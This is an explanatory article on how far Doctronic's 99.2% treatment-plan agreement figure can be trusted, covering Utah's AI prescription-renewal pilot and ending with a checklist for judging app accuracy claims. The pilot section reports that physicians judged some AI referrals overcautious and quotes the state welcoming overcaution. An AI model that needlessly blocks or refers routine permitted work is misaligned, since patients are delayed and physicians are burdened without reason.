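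The evidence supports this version of the claim: in 496 of 500 non-emergency telehealth visits in March 2025, a language model judged Doctronic's treatment plan broadly compatible with the plan of a clinician who had already received Doctronic's notes.

### The company's reasons for its design

Hayat and colleagues measured agreement rather than correctness because the right answer is sometimes ambiguous. They argue that when doctors begin treatment before they are certain of the diagnosis, as often happens, a safe and suitable plan matters more than the name of the illness. This is a fair argument, since a patient with a sore throat gains little from learning which virus caused it.

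They also wanted to test the system on real patients instead of vignettes, and to judge the results in a way that others could repeat. Publishing the instructions word for word makes the judging easier to repeat, and most vendors publish far less. An uncertain diagnosis is a reason to follow patients for a few weeks and see how they do, as the authors propose for future studies, but it doesn't justify showing the clinicians the chatbot's answer first.

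### How Utah used the study

The 99.2% figure was soon used for a purpose the study wasn't designed for. Doctronic shared its data with regulators in Utah, according to Deseret News (2026). In January 2026 the state announced a pilot program in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), the results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed Utah's Department of Commerce.

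Renewing a prescription is a different task from planning treatment for a new complaint. The system has to detect when a drug no longer suits the patient. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical licensing board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The urgent care study didn't test whether the system can detect such changes. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the evidence on the system's performance before the launch as limited.

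In the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest of the time. Across both groups, physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions.

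That 85% doesn't refute the 99.2%, because the tasks and definitions of agreement were different. In many of the disagreements, the AI erred toward caution. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that in a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome".

A third figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. A second physician reviewed a case only if the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing recommendations the AI had already made, so their judgments could have had the same bias as in the original study. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review.

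About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

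Utah has since made it harder for Doctronic to renew prescriptions without a physician approving each one. The company could originally do so after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 within each group of drugs and permission from the Utah Office of AI Policy. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* also states that taking part in the program is not a state endorsement. On October 5, 2026, a physician still had to authorize every request, according to iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026).

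### Questions to ask about any app's figure

The same checks work for other apps. After each question comes the answer that should lower a reader's confidence.

1. What does the percentage measure, and what counted as correct? *The company just calls it "accuracy", or it counted loosely similar answers as matches.*
2. Who chose the cases, and which ones did they leave out? *The company chose them, or it dropped some without reporting how many.*
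3. How many separate patients or vignettes were there, and how many were emergencies? *There were only a few dozen, or the hundreds of "cases" were copies of a few.*
4. Who entered the symptoms? *Doctors or company staff entered them from written cases.*
5. Who decided the right answer, and had they seen the app's answer first? *One person or an AI model decided alone, or the judges had already read the app's advice.*
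6. What would doctors, or an app that always gives the same advice, have scored on the same cases? *Nobody made the comparison, or the app did no better than the constant answer.*
7. Which version did the researchers test, and when? *The company doesn't specify, or it has changed the app substantially since.*
8. Did anyone find out what happened to the patients? *No, or only for the few who reported back.*
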